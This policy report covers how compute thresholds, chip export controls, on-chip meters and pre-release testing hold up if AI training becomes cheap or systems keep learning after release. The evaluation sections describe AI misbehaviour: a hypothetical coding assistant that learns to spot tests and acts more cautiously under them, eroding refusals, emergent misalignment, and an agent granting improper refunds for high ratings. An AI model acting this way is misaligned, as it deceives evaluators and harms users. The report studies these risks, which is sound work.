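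Local learning adds even less compute that anyone could count. A user who spent a year training on a data-centre chip at full speed would add about 3 × 10²² FLOP, or half a percent of the example model's original training compute. That compute would also count as the user's. The EU applies a separate test to people who modify someone else's model, with a limit far above this amount, and the state laws count only the compute a company itself used. The original model might have passed a threshold before release, which would have required its developer to assess its risks. A copy could later learn something dangerous while its training compute, for legal purposes, stayed the same as on the day its user downloaded it.

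## Would chip export controls still slow rivals?

Export controls keep the best chips away from a rival country, which leaves developers there with less compute for whatever they want to build. Unlike compute thresholds, they don't require anyone to count the FLOP that went into a model. The United States has imposed such controls on China since 2022, and justifies them mainly as a way to keep American technology out of China's military.

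The policy works only if all of these assumptions hold:

1. A frontier model takes a very large amount of compute.
2. That much compute takes large numbers of the most advanced chips.
3. Only a few firms can make those chips, and the United States and its allies can control where they go.
4. A country that can't buy the chips can't make up the difference with better methods.

Low-compute training breaks the first link. It also breaks the fourth, because a method that needs a thousandth of the compute would appeal to a country short of chips. Local learning breaks the second, since copies that learn on users' own hardware don't need data-centre chips. Hosted learning leaves all four intact and may strengthen the first, because a system that trains on its users' conversations needs chips for as long as it has users. The third link doesn't depend on how AI works, though China's own chip industry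 is straining it.

### What the United States has restricted

The controls of October 2022 covered advanced chips, supercomputers and some chipmaking equipment, according to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. A year later, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) revised them. Exporters could no longer send the chips to other countries for companies headquartered in China, but the revision didn't expressly stop those companies from renting time on chips abroad. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand then became some of the largest importers of advanced American chips.

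In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which sorted countries into tiers for chip exports and added a control on the weights of some models. In May the Trump administration announced that it wouldn't enforce the rule.

It then loosened the controls on China itself. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) ended the near-automatic refusal of licences for Nvidia's H200, a Hopper-generation chip, and similar products, and officials now decide case by case. Shipments of a product to China may not exceed half of what its maker ships to American customers, an American laboratory must test samples, and the buyer must screen anyone who uses the chips remotely.

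Far fewer chips have reached China than these licences would allow. Between December 2025 and May 2026, the Commerce Department approved sales of more than 879,000 of the 3.4 million chips that companies had asked to sell (Goel, 2026, *Trump admin cleared over 879k AI chip sales to Chinese firms*). In July a senior official told Congress that exports of the H200 had been "minimal". Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in the quarter ending 25 October, but announced in November that it had stopped. According to *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (Financial Express, 2026), about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for Beijing's permission to enter the mainland, and several large Chinese internet companies had obtained about 10,000 each.

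A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 covers the rented chips. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that suppliers and data centres anywhere in the world now need a licence if a data centre gives a Chinese company access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", the Bureau's measure of speed. That is about 750 H100 or H200 chips. The rule also requires licences for exports to Brazil and the four South-East Asian countries above, with an exception for American companies, and it formally cancels the AI Diffusion Rule. The Bureau had previously advised that renting out computing power was not an export. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the Bureau had also supported a bill to give it authority over remote access, apparently because it thought it lacked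 that authority. The rule might therefore be open to a challenge in court.

Congress may go further. Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, reported in early December that three bills had cleared the last obstacle to joining the annual defence bill, which had not yet passed:

- The AI Overwatch Act would block sales to China of chips as good as Nvidia's Blackwell, the generation after Hopper, for at least 18 months.
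- The Match Act would press allied countries to restrict the sale of chipmaking tools.
- The Chip Security Act would require a way to check where exported chips are.

A former congressman argues in Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026) that such bills would repeat a mistake from 1998, when Congress put commercial satellites under the same export rules as missiles. Foreign manufacturers responded by building satellites without American parts. He says that Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, up from more than 300,000 a year earlier. That is a warning about the third link, although the figure doesn't measure what the chips can do. His claim that the controls caused this growth is weaker. Beijing would probably have backed Huawei anyway, because it wants Chinese companies to buy Chinese processors and has been limiting imports of the H200 even though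 Washington allows them.

### What DeepSeek did and did not show

The fourth link became a public dispute after DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) compares V3 with Meta's Llama 3.1, which performed about as well or slightly worse. Meta used 30.84 million chip-hours on Nvidia's H100, while DeepSeek reported 2.788 million on the H800, a less capable chip from the same generation. This elevenfold difference suggests that a company under export controls can come close to the frontier with much less hardware than a rich American company used.

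The comparison has several weaknesses. Some people doubt DeepSeek's numbers. The total covers only the training of the released model, not the earlier experiments. Meta was also not the most efficient American developer, so part of the gap may reflect Meta's choices. DeepSeek also had good chips, since the H800 belonged to the generation that American companies were using at the time.

The absolute number of chip-hours matters more for export controls than the ratio. Ten thousand chips could deliver the 2.788 million chip-hours used to train V3 in under twelve days, and several Chinese companies each have about ten thousand H200s. To prevent another V3, the controls would have to limit each company to hundreds of chips, which they have never come close to doing.

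Chinese AI executives nevertheless say that the shortage hurts. DeepSeek's chief executive has said that money was never the company's difficulty and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts* reports that Martin Lau, the president of Tencent, said the November rule "sets everyone back in China". Both men would benefit from looser rules, so their word alone isn't enough. But sellers asked to export 3.4 million chips in six months, which also suggests that the shortage hurts.

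The models themselves provide better evidence. Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell* (November 2026) reports which chips created the weights of ten Chinese open-weight models. Traces of a model's random starting weights survive training. Those starting weights depend partly on how many processor cores the chip has, so the researchers could search for the chip layout that reproduces them. Six models that DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group have released since April 2026 matched Blackwell chips, which the United States bars companies from selling to China. Earlier models from the same companies matched Hopper chips.

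Financial Express' *Nvidia’s export-restricted chips, China’s AI rise* (2026) adds that the researchers tried the method on 24 models whose developers had named their hardware, and it was right every time. They estimate that DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Moonshot's Kimi K3 each needed thousands of Blackwell chips for two to three months, but have little confidence in that figure. The fingerprint also doesn't prove that the same chips did the rest of the training, or show where they were. The Vanguard's *Study Links Six Chinese AI Models to Nvidia Blackwell Chips* (2026) reports that renting the chips abroad did not appear to be illegal, although the Bureau now maintains that its 2023 rule already prohibited it.

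If the finding is right, recent Chinese models are weak evidence that better methods can replace chips, and much stronger evidence that restricted chips got past the controls. Many people read DeepSeek's success as a sign that methods can replace chips, but DeepSeek was already famous for its efficiency and still moved to the newest hardware it could get.

### Whether finding better methods takes chips too

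If researchers need big clusters to discover better methods, export controls slow a rival's search for them as well as its training runs, and the fourth link is stronger than it looks.

In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) concludes that American export controls are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress in rival countries. Barnett, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety group, listed 36 pre-training techniques used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and estimated how much computation each one took in the paper that introduced it. The experiments behind the transformer took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, which one current data-centre chip could do in eleven hours at full speed. Nine of the 36 took almost none, because they were faster ways of doing the same mathematics. About half of the techniques could still have been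 developed if every researcher had been limited to eight H100s.

His method counts only the experiments in published papers, so it misses failed attempts, later tests at larger scale and anything the leading companies keep secret. The computation required is also rising, by a factor of about 2.5 a year among techniques that needed a significant amount. If that continues, the typical new technique in 2028 will take around 10²⁴ FLOP, and the typical set of hardware will be about 1,000 H100s. The new limit of 750 would then be a nuisance for a Chinese start-up that rents its chips abroad. A company with 10,000 H200s could still run ten such experiments at once if it didn't need the chips for anything else.

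Sanderson and colleagues look at where each technique is useful. They measure a technique by its compute-equivalent gain:

gain = compute the old method needs ÷ compute the new method needs for the same performance

They estimate a gain of 20 to 50 for the transformer. They call it compute-dependent because its advantage appears mostly in large models, while older designs do better in small ones. They also count mixture of experts, which uses only some of a model's weights for each token, as compute-dependent. Other techniques are compute-independent and help at any size. In their own experiments with small models, the compute-independent techniques together gave a gain of up to 3.5, while the compute-dependent ones made the smallest models worse. They conclude that hardware controls can slow progress but can't stop it, and probably affect the largest advances most.

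*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) estimates that better algorithms have made frontier developers tens of thousands of times more efficient, while developers of small models have gained only about as much from better algorithms as from better hardware. A technique that helps at large scale may look unimportant in a small test, so a researcher without a large cluster could discover it without realising its value.

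A simple model in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) helps to show what follows. Let *T* be a developer's training compute and *A* the quality of the best methods available. Economists usually assume that capability is the product of the two:

*C* = *A* × *T*

In the extreme case where better methods only work with enough compute behind them, capability is instead

*C* = *T* × (the smaller of *A* and *T*)

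Suppose an American company has 100 units of compute and a Chinese one has 10, and that methods improve from *A* = 10 to *A* = 100. Under the first formula, both companies become ten times as capable. Under the second, the American company's capability rises from 1,000 to 10,000 while the Chinese company's stays at 100, even if it reads every paper the American one publishes. Export controls would be very effective if the second formula held.

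The real world is probably somewhere between the two, and nobody knows how much of the pattern is a law of nature. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* suggests instead that developers found methods suited to huge clusters because they kept getting bigger clusters. Barnett similarly thinks tight limits on compute might push researchers towards methods that need less of it. If so, a country short of chips has the strongest reason to look for such methods, and export controls would make the rival a little more likely to find them first.

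Methods also spread. In the model in *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026), developers with little compute eventually reach any given level of performance, as long as the field shares some of its progress. Secrecy at the leading companies makes this take longer.

### Chips after a discovery

With the thousandfold gain of the cheap-training case, training a model at today's frontier would take 6 × 10²¹ FLOP. A Chinese company that rented the 750 chips it may still use abroad without a licence could finish that run in a little over two hours at full speed. Export controls could no longer keep anyone from reaching today's level of ability. They could still limit how far a rival went beyond it, because the company with the most chips also gets the most out of a better method. How much that limit matters depends on whether the danger comes from the best model in the world or from any model above a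 certain level.

Secrecy would matter more than hardware in the first months. Chip controls could not keep a rival from using a published method. If the inventors kept it secret, the rival would have to steal or rediscover it, and how long that took would depend on whether Barnett or *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* is right. Byrnes expects the experiments to be small throughout, so in his view even a shortage of chips would not hinder the rival.

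### Chips and learning from users

Hosted learning may be the one change that makes export controls more effective. The service in the earlier example, which gives a billion answers a day, needs more than 9,000 chips if it also learns from every token. A company with 10,000 H200s would have to use nearly all of them to keep that service running and learning, leaving little for experiments or for training a successor. A company with ten times as many chips could do all three.

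The advantage might also grow, because a provider with more chips can serve more people, and if the system learns from them, it improves faster and attracts more users. Today's controls would apply directly to this kind of service. A data centre just under the 750-chip limit could give about 320 million such answers a day without learning from users, or about 80 million with learning. The November rule exempts chips that a Chinese company uses only for commercial recommender systems, such as those that suggest products to online shoppers, but a chatbot that learns from its users wouldn't qualify.

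Several things could weaken this argument. A system that trained on only a small part of its traffic would need few extra chips. Serving customers also involves many separate requests, so a company can use a larger number of weaker chips, and Huawei is producing more of those every year. Weaker chips are harder to use for a single large training run, where thousands of chips must constantly exchange results. A rival could also use distillation to gain part of what the leading system had learned, without having its users.

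The strongest objection is that nobody has shown that learning from millions of users produces large gains. Cursor's loop for learning from its users, the closest commercial example, produced only modest ones. If the gains remain that small, a rival loses little by not learning from use, and chips matter for serving customers about as much as they do now. If the gains turn out to be large, the number of chips a country can use every day will matter more than the size of its largest training run, and controls that limit the total stock of chips will work better than controls aimed at big clusters.

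Local learning makes a country's stock of data-centre chips nearly irrelevant. Copies of an open-weight model would learn on consumer hardware that the controls don't cover, and anyone in China could download the model. Export controls could affect only the original training, and only if the developer was in a country subject to them.

### Controls built into the chip

A government that licenses a chip for export usually can't track it once it leaves the country. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* points out that export controls depend on officials being able to check who uses a chip after its sale, notice when it moves through a third country, and stop a banned customer from getting the same computing power through the cloud. The controls themselves don't give officials any of these abilities. One answer is to build checks into the hardware.

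Checking a chip's location is the simplest version, and the Chip Security Act would require something like it. The chip could answer a signal from a known server, and the delay would show roughly how far apart they were. The Semiconductor Industry Association called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". However, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), Representative Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, says Nvidia's engineers and staff privately told him they could do it. The company didn't confirm his account, but around the start of December it announced that smaller cloud companies outside the United States would have to run software that can report where Nvidia's processors are.

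The bill may not require that much. Rehman (2026) finds in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the version a House committee passed in March would let the Commerce Department rely on periodic inspections alone. The owner of a smuggled chip could move it before an inspector arrived.

A more ambitious idea is for the chip to count its own operations and stop when it reaches a licensed limit. Ansari compares three designs. The first spreads thousands of security circuits across the chip, each of which uses up an allowance that only a valid licence can renew. Ten thousand of them would take up less than 1% of an H100. The second routes all the chip's inputs and outputs through a separate guard processor in a sealed enclosure, which is easier to protect but might slow the chip down. The third adapts the performance counters already in Nvidia's chips. It would cost the least, but Ansari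 considers it the easiest to cheat, because engineers designed those counters for finding faults and software can access them.

No working prototype of a governance-grade meter appears to exist. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop one, and another four years before enough of the new chips are in use. Work that started in the spring of 2026 would therefore reach that point between late 2031 and 2034. By then the United States and its allies may no longer dominate chipmaking, and Huawei's chips would not include an American meter.

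Meters depend on the first link of the chain as much as export controls do, because they can identify a dangerous training run only if it uses far more computation than ordinary work. If training took only 6 × 10²¹ FLOP, a hundred chips sharing the work would each do about 2% of what a busy data-centre chip does in a month. An allowance low enough to stop that run would also stop nearly every legitimate customer. Location checks would work somewhat better, because a government could still learn that a hundred chips had gone missing, though it would have little reason to notice so few.

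## Can a test before release speak for a system that keeps learning?

Compute thresholds and export controls act on hardware, while pre-deployment evaluation examines the model itself. Evaluation would therefore still work if training became cheap, as long as someone knew about the model and tested it. A system that keeps learning after release is harder to evaluate, because the test results apply to an earlier version than the one people are using.

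### What a test result covers

An evaluator can report only whether a particular checkpoint did something under particular conditions, but developers and regulators want to know what the product will do in millions of conversations. Part of the gap comes from the range of things users might ask, and evaluators narrow it by trying many prompts and several variants of the model. The rest comes from having to infer how the product will behave from how the checkpoint behaved. With a frozen model that inference is trivial, since both have the same weights.

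*When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break*, a January 2026 post by Fazl Barez for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, describes how a government's AI safety institute relies on a model staying the same after release. The institute receives a model, tests it and writes a report, and the developer then releases the model. The report stays valid until the next version comes out.

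Companies follow the same logic in their published safety frameworks. They define levels of dangerous ability, test new models against them, and use the results to decide which safeguards a model needs. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow such a framework, so the law now relies on the same assumption.

The safeguards also depend on the frozen checkpoint. Pacchiardi and colleagues point out that developers use tests done before release to calibrate their filters and the monitors that read a model's written reasoning. If the system then learns, a monitor may raise alarms about requests the system now handles properly, or miss kinds of failure that didn't exist when developers calibrated it. A 2025 keynote, *What happens after we solve continual learning?*, notes that many methods for making models safe also "assume a single static base model".

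### How a result expires

Barez imagines a coding assistant called CodeBot, whose weights change whenever a programmer accepts, rejects or corrects a suggestion. Before release, evaluators find that it refuses to write malware and gives limited help in exploiting known software flaws. He describes three ways those findings could stop being true within six months.

One problem is capability drift. Security researchers discuss software flaws with CodeBot for legitimate reasons, and CodeBot gradually gets better at exploiting those flaws, although nobody intended that.

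Continued learning can also erode refusals. When CodeBot turns down a request, some users reply that they are security professionals with permission to attack the target system, and many are telling the truth. If CodeBot learns from whatever satisfies users, it learns that people who object usually mean no harm, and it refuses less and less.

CodeBot might also learn to recognise tests. Evaluators tend to ask formal, systematic questions, and a system that learned this pattern could behave more cautiously with them than with other users.

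These are thought experiments, and they aren't equally likely. The erosion of refusals requires the least, since the system only has to learn from users' satisfaction, as Cursor's does. Capability drift requires ordinary use to teach the system real skills, and there is still little evidence that it does. The system could learn to recognise tests only if it learned something about them, and Barez worries that constant testing would itself teach it to pass. Evaluators can prevent most of this by testing a copy with its learning switched off, though the system might still learn about the tests from other sources.

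He suggests limiting how far a system may drift from its tested state, logging what it has learned, separating the parts that hold safe behaviour from the parts that learn, and continuing certification after release. He concedes that none of these measures is fully developed, and thinks large-scale continual learning in frontier models is still some way off.

### Testing a path instead of a snapshot

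Pacchiardi, Barez and colleagues propose a replacement for the single test. A system's internal state, *z*, is a poor thing to evaluate because it contains billions of numbers, most of which don't correspond to any particular behaviour. Psychologists have a similar problem with people, so they describe them by fairly stable traits instead of by their genes and every past experience. In the same way, the paper describes a system by a behavioural profile, *b*, which combines capabilities, such as planning several steps ahead or helping with a chemical synthesis, with propensities, such as refusing certain requests or answering honestly. The profile leaves out particular facts, like a customer's billing record, and the tools a system can use, because they affect behaviour only in specific situations.

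As the system learns, its profile changes, and the sequence of profiles is its trajectory. Two copies with different users follow different trajectories. A trajectory can go wrong without an attacker, and changing one trait can also change another that seems unrelated. In one case the paper cites, a developer rewarded a model for a "Nerdy" conversational personality, and the model began to mention goblins more often.

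Ideally, evaluators would repeat every test after each step of learning, but they can't do that for a general-purpose system that learns often and separately for each user. The paper therefore proposes two more modest goals: to map the profiles that a system could reach and their probabilities, and to forecast how a particular copy's profile will change.

The map would come from a sandbox, a controlled environment where many copies of the system go through long sequences of sessions. Evaluators can write the inputs themselves, have simulated users react to what the system does, or let the system choose its own next task. The system learns from feedback after each round. At regular intervals, the evaluators pause the learning, run ordinary tests, and record the profile.

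The forecasts would come from predictive monitors. Each sandbox run provides training examples, each made up of a state, the interactions that followed, and the profile evaluators then measured. A monitor trained on enough of these could estimate the chance that a copy in real use will develop a dangerous trait, early enough for someone to intervene. Researchers have already built a simple version for learning within a single conversation.

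Pacchiardi and colleagues are frank that this may not work. One obstacle is chaos, in which tiny differences between two systems grow exponentially:

difference after *t* sessions ≈ difference at the start × *e*^(λ*t*)

Here λ, the Lyapunov exponent, measures how fast the difference grows. Suppose the difference doubles every ten sessions, and a forecast becomes useless once the difference has grown a thousandfold. The forecast then works for about 100 sessions. Measuring the starting state a thousand times more precisely would add only another 100. Weather forecasts have this problem even though meteorologists understand the equations well.

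The other obstacle is that a system may have several attractors, which are regions of possible states that it settles into and rarely leaves. Even if every sandbox run ends in a harmless attractor, an unusual sequence of inputs may lead to a harmful one that the evaluators never reached. In both cases, a single run can prove that the problem exists, but no number of runs can rule it out.

The paper therefore recommends that developers build systems that evaluators can forecast. Developers could choose learning rules that shrink small differences between copies, cap how much experience a system accumulates, and install circuit breakers that pause or reverse the learning when a monitor can no longer track it. The paper acknowledges that these measures would be voluntary.

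The paper also responds to people who think filters on a system's output are enough, arguing that a filter may miss a new ability or catch it too late. Others object that evaluators already explore possible behaviour when they retrain a model before release. The paper agrees that the aim is similar, but says those tests ignore what happens to a particular copy afterwards. A third objection is that no general-purpose learning system can avoid chaos and multiple attractors. The paper replies that nobody knows yet whether this is true, and that experiments would help to settle it. The proposal is therefore still a research programme, and a regulator couldn't adopt it today.

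### How many copies to simulate

Suppose that a developer plans to release a system in which every user's copy learns separately, and that one copy in 10,000 will drift into dangerous behaviour. The developer simulates *n* independent copies. If a fraction *p* of copies goes wrong, the chance of seeing at least one bad copy is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

For a 95% chance, *n* has to be about 3 ÷ *p*, which here means about 30,000 trajectories.

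| Share of copies that become dangerous | Trajectories needed for a 95% chance of seeing one | Chance of seeing one in 1,000 trajectories | Dangerous copies among a million users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | Over 99.9% | 10,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 63% | 1,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 9.5% | 100 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3,000,000 | 0.1% | 1 |

If one copy in 10,000 is dangerous, a developer that simulated 1,000 copies would probably see nothing wrong and then release about 100 dangerous copies to its first million users. If it simulated 30,000 copies and all stayed safe, it could be 95% confident that the true rate was below one in 10,000. This assumes that the tests detect every dangerous copy. If they detect only half, the developer needs to simulate 60,000 copies for the same confidence.

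Computation is less of an obstacle than one might expect. If each simulated copy of the 100-billion-weight model from earlier examples produced 100,000 tokens a day for six months and trained once on each token, 30,000 copies would need about 4 × 10²³ FLOP. That is about 7% of the model's original training compute, or about five days on a thousand chips at full speed. Simulated users would add to this.

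Making the simulated months resemble real ones is harder. The post *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* argues that developers could probably fill a synthetic memory to a realistic size, but would find it much harder to imitate the chains of cause and effect that build up over months of real work. If the simulated copies all have similar experiences, testing 30,000 of them may provide much less information than testing 30,000 independent ones.

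The calculation also assumes that drift is random, but an attacker looks for the rare path on purpose. According to the post, an attacker could also feed a system harmful lessons one at a time. That would be harder to notice than a harmful dataset submitted all at once for fine-tuning. Random sampling gives almost no protection against such an attacker, so evaluators would need adversarial runs as well.

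### What happened in related experiments

Nobody appears to have tracked the safety of a general-purpose system that changes its own weights over months of real use. The closest evidence comes from models that people retrained on purpose, models that trained themselves in the lab, and agents with growing memories.

Retraining can weaken a model's safety even when the new material is harmless. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) summarises earlier findings that as few as ten harmful examples can undo a model's safety training, and that widely used, harmless sets of instructions also erode it. In *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment*, Elcock, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained four small open models, with between 1.7 and 8 billion weights, on maths and programming. They compared 15 aspects of the models' behaviour before and after, including refusals,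 truthfulness and willingness to accept correction.

Training the models to imitate worked answers moved the scores by 4.96 percentage points on average. Individual changes ranged from a loss of 26 points to a gain of 18, and gains were about as common as losses. Reinforcement learning on problems that a program can check moved the scores by only 1.53 points. A penalty for departing from the original model's answers roughly halved the drift caused by imitation training, though it also reduced the gains.

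This is mildly reassuring for continual learning, because it suggests that the amount of drift depends on the method and that developers can limit it. But a chatbot's users don't provide rewards as clean and checkable as those of a maths problem. Elcock and colleagues also found that when some behaviours partly returned to normal, the model's internal representations kept moving away from where they started. Someone who tested only behaviour could therefore wrongly conclude that the model had recovered.

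The most alarming result is emergent misalignment, in which training on one narrow task makes a model behave badly in general. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) recounts the original discovery. Researchers trained GPT-4o on nothing but insecure code, and it then told users to electrocute themselves and recommended wiping out humanity. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), training a 70-billion-weight model on risky financial data raised the share of misaligned answers from zero to 40.7%.

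Ordinary use probably wouldn't make a system broadly misaligned. Domingues and colleagues trained eight open models on 13 harmful datasets, and for 12 of the datasets they also trained controls on the same prompts with good answers. The controls showed almost no misalignment. According to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), even training on insecure code largely loses this effect if the training material presents the code as part of a security course. A system that learned from honest work should therefore be fairly safe, unless its feedback rewarded bad answers. The same paper reports that spreading a fixed amount of bad data over more subjects made the broad misalignment worse, which is a concern for a system that learns a little from many subjects.

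Two findings support the idea of forecasting how a model will change. The persona paper traced the effect to a small set of directions in the model's internal state that existed before the retraining. Blocking them during training cut the misaligned share from 27.7% to zero. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) used a model's internal activity before narrow training to partly predict its scores on particular questions afterward. Barez hopes for something like this, since checking whether the mechanisms behind refusals are still intact could take less work than testing thousands of prompts. He says the tools for following such mechanisms through learning don't exist yet.

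*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) comes nearer to continual learning, because its systems learned from experience they produced themselves. In one experiment, two models with 7 billion weights each trained themselves for 200 steps on programming problems they had invented. Their safety, tested every ten steps, declined gradually. One was a base model, which hadn't been through the usual safety training, so it started with less safe behavior to lose than a commercial product would.

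Memory alone had a larger effect. A programming agent built on a 480-billion-weight model worked through a set of software problems three times and saved the strategies it found. Its weights didn't change, but with those strategies in its context, the share of harmful requests it refused fell from 99.4% to 54.4%, and the share it carried out rose from 0.6% to 20.6%.

In another test, a customer-service agent stayed safe for the first 50 of 100 simulated rounds. Then it granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and concluded that refunds bring high ratings. By round 60 its safety had collapsed, though a test at round 50 would have given no warning. The researchers used only ten test questions at each stage, so the exact size of the drop is uncertain. But the pattern resembles an attractor, since every refund that earned a good rating would strengthen the habit.

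Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026) ran the most careful study of memory, *Remembering More, Risking More*, and in effect built a small version of the sandbox. They first showed why a provider can't simply count incidents over time. When an agent worked through a real mailbox from Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001, its violations piled up, but so did those of an agent with no memory, because the emails grew more sensitive as the company failed. To separate the effect of memory from that of the emails, they saved the agent's memory after every 200 interactions and put the same 40 questions to each saved copy without letting the agent learn from them. They counted a violation only if an agent without memory answered the same question safely.

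The violation rate usually rose as the memory grew. In simulated medical and university offices, it reached 30 to 50% for memory systems that search widely through old records, and stayed at 10 to 20% for one that keeps only recent exchanges. These rates overstate the everyday risk, because the researchers chose questions that had already caused trouble in a pilot run. With randomly chosen questions, the rates were lower but rose in the same way. The researchers also tested agents that control a user's computer on 20 tasks, with up to 20,000 tokens of harmless notes. Violations rose in all seven combinations of model and platform, least for Claude Opus 4.6, and no agent pointed out the problem.

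These findings are good evidence that testing an agent with an empty memory doesn't show how it will behave with a full one, and some evaluators have begun to act on this. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), for example, compares models with and without accumulated memory. The evidence about agents that update their weights is weaker. In *One Rollout Is All You Get* (2026), an agent that operates websites and phone apps improved its own weights from its attempts at recurring tasks. The experiment measured success at those tasks, which were taken from benchmarks rather than real users, and the paper acknowledges that "the cost of persistence is drift". How much such drift would affect safety in a widely used product is still unknown.

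### Inspecting, resetting and rolling back

Defenders of testing can reply that a system can still be checked and corrected as it changes. People can read and delete a memory made of text, a provider can return to an earlier checkpoint, and evaluators can test a hosted system as often as they like. The post on agents that learn accepts much of this. It considers the risks far more serious when a system can change without limit and in ways nobody can read. It also sees advantages in learning, because readable memories give monitors something extra to check, and a provider could quickly correct a fault it noticed.

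Reading the notes helps less than it seems to, because the problem may not lie in any single note. In one of Al-Tawaha and colleagues' examples, an assistant in a medical practice correctly stores one patient's diabetes treatment and later uses it in a reply to another patient. A reviewer would have found nothing wrong with the note. Faults in memory are also easy to miss. *Memory as Infrastructure* (2026), a record of months of software development with an AI agent, describes how the agent proposed building a component the project already had in three consecutive sessions, although it was given the documents describing that component each time. *Your Agents Are Aging Too* (2026) cites an agent that worked reliably for weeks and then got worse without warning after its memory was reorganised.

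Automatic checks do better. Al-Tawaha and colleagues built a monitor that checks what an agent has retrieved before the agent answers. It caught 97% of the violations in the medical office and 98% in the university one, but judging by its other scores, roughly half or more of its alarms were false. Shao and colleagues told their programming agent to treat its memories only as references, which raised its refusal rate from 54.4% to 66.9%. Deleting the whole memory works completely, but the user loses everything the agent has learned.

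Restoring an earlier checkpoint of a model's weights is more reliable than trying to repair them. After the self-training experiment, extra safety training raised one model's safety score only from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its original level. Steering the model trained on financial data back towards honesty left more than 20% of its answers misaligned. Restoring a checkpoint from before the fault removes it entirely, along with everything else the system has learned since. But the provider has to notice the fault first and know which checkpoint came before it.

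The schedule of tests therefore matters, because a provider that tests every copy once a week may leave a dangerous one in use for up to a week. If the provider keeps a separate version for each of 10,000 customers and gives each version an automatic test of 10,000 answers every day, the tests would occupy about 230 chips with the example model, a small fraction of what a large hosted service needs anyway. The provider could afford these automatic tests, but not expert red-teaming of all 10,000 versions.

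If the provider updates one shared model from everyone's use, there is only one series of versions, and the provider can test each before putting it into service, as Cursor does every five hours. Testing before release then works almost as well as it does for a fixed model, although only automatic tests fit into so short a cycle. According to the post on agents that learn, companies may keep their least restricted learning systems for internal use and sell frequent snapshots of them. Tests before release would still cover what the public used, but they would miss the risks inside the company.

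If training is cheap, a test before release still applies to the released model. But a small team could release a model that no institute had examined, and a thorough evaluation by experts might cost more than the training.

Local learning rules out every remedy that depends on a provider, so evaluators could act only before release. Their best test would be to deliberately retrain the model towards dangerous behaviour, as some already do with open-weight models, and see how much of it the model learns. If determined experts can't teach it to help with a biological weapon, a few weeks of ordinary use probably won't either. That inference weakens with each month the copies keep learning, so evaluators would have to say in advance how long their result would hold.

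## When does a changed system have to be assessed again?

Evaluators can say how long a test result should hold only if somebody has decided how much a system can change before the result is no longer valid. Regulators of machines, cars and medical devices faced this question long before AI. Most settled on some form of "substantial modification", a change after which the law treats a product as new. The triggers for reassessment that now apply to AI, or could serve as a model for it, measure quite different things.

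| Rule | What triggers a new duty | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | A change that the first assessment didn't plan for and that affects compliance or the intended purpose | A new assessment |
| European Commission guidelines, general-purpose models | Another company modifies the model with more than a third of its original training compute | That company takes on a provider's duties for its changes |
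| California's SB 53 | The developer releases a "substantially modified" frontier model | A new public report |
| Early safety frameworks of AI companies | A set increase in compute, or a set period of further training | New tests for dangerous abilities |
| US medical device rules | A significant change outside an approved plan | A new application |
| UN vehicle rules | A software update that affects anything the approval covers | The manufacturer returns to the authority |

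### Changes that the provider planned in advance

Under the AI Act, a high-risk system must be assessed again after a "substantial modification". High-risk systems are those used in sensitive areas such as hiring, education and law enforcement, or as safety parts of regulated products such as medical devices. Before selling one, its provider must check it against the Act's requirements, a procedure called conformity assessment. Under Article 3(23), a later change is a substantial modification if the provider didn't foresee or plan it in that assessment, and it either affects compliance with the requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. If another company made the change, that company becomes the provider.

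Under Article 43(4), a change to a system that keeps learning isn't substantial if the provider determined it in advance, assessed it and described it in the technical documentation. Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, explains that learning from users' feedback can qualify, as long as the system stays within the limits of the original risk assessment. For example, a company that sells software for ranking job applicants could state in its documentation that the model retrains every month on new applications, that its accuracy will stay above 90% for both men and women, and that it will use no other kind of data. Retraining within those limits would not require a new assessment, but adding a feature that judges applicants' video recordings would probably need one.

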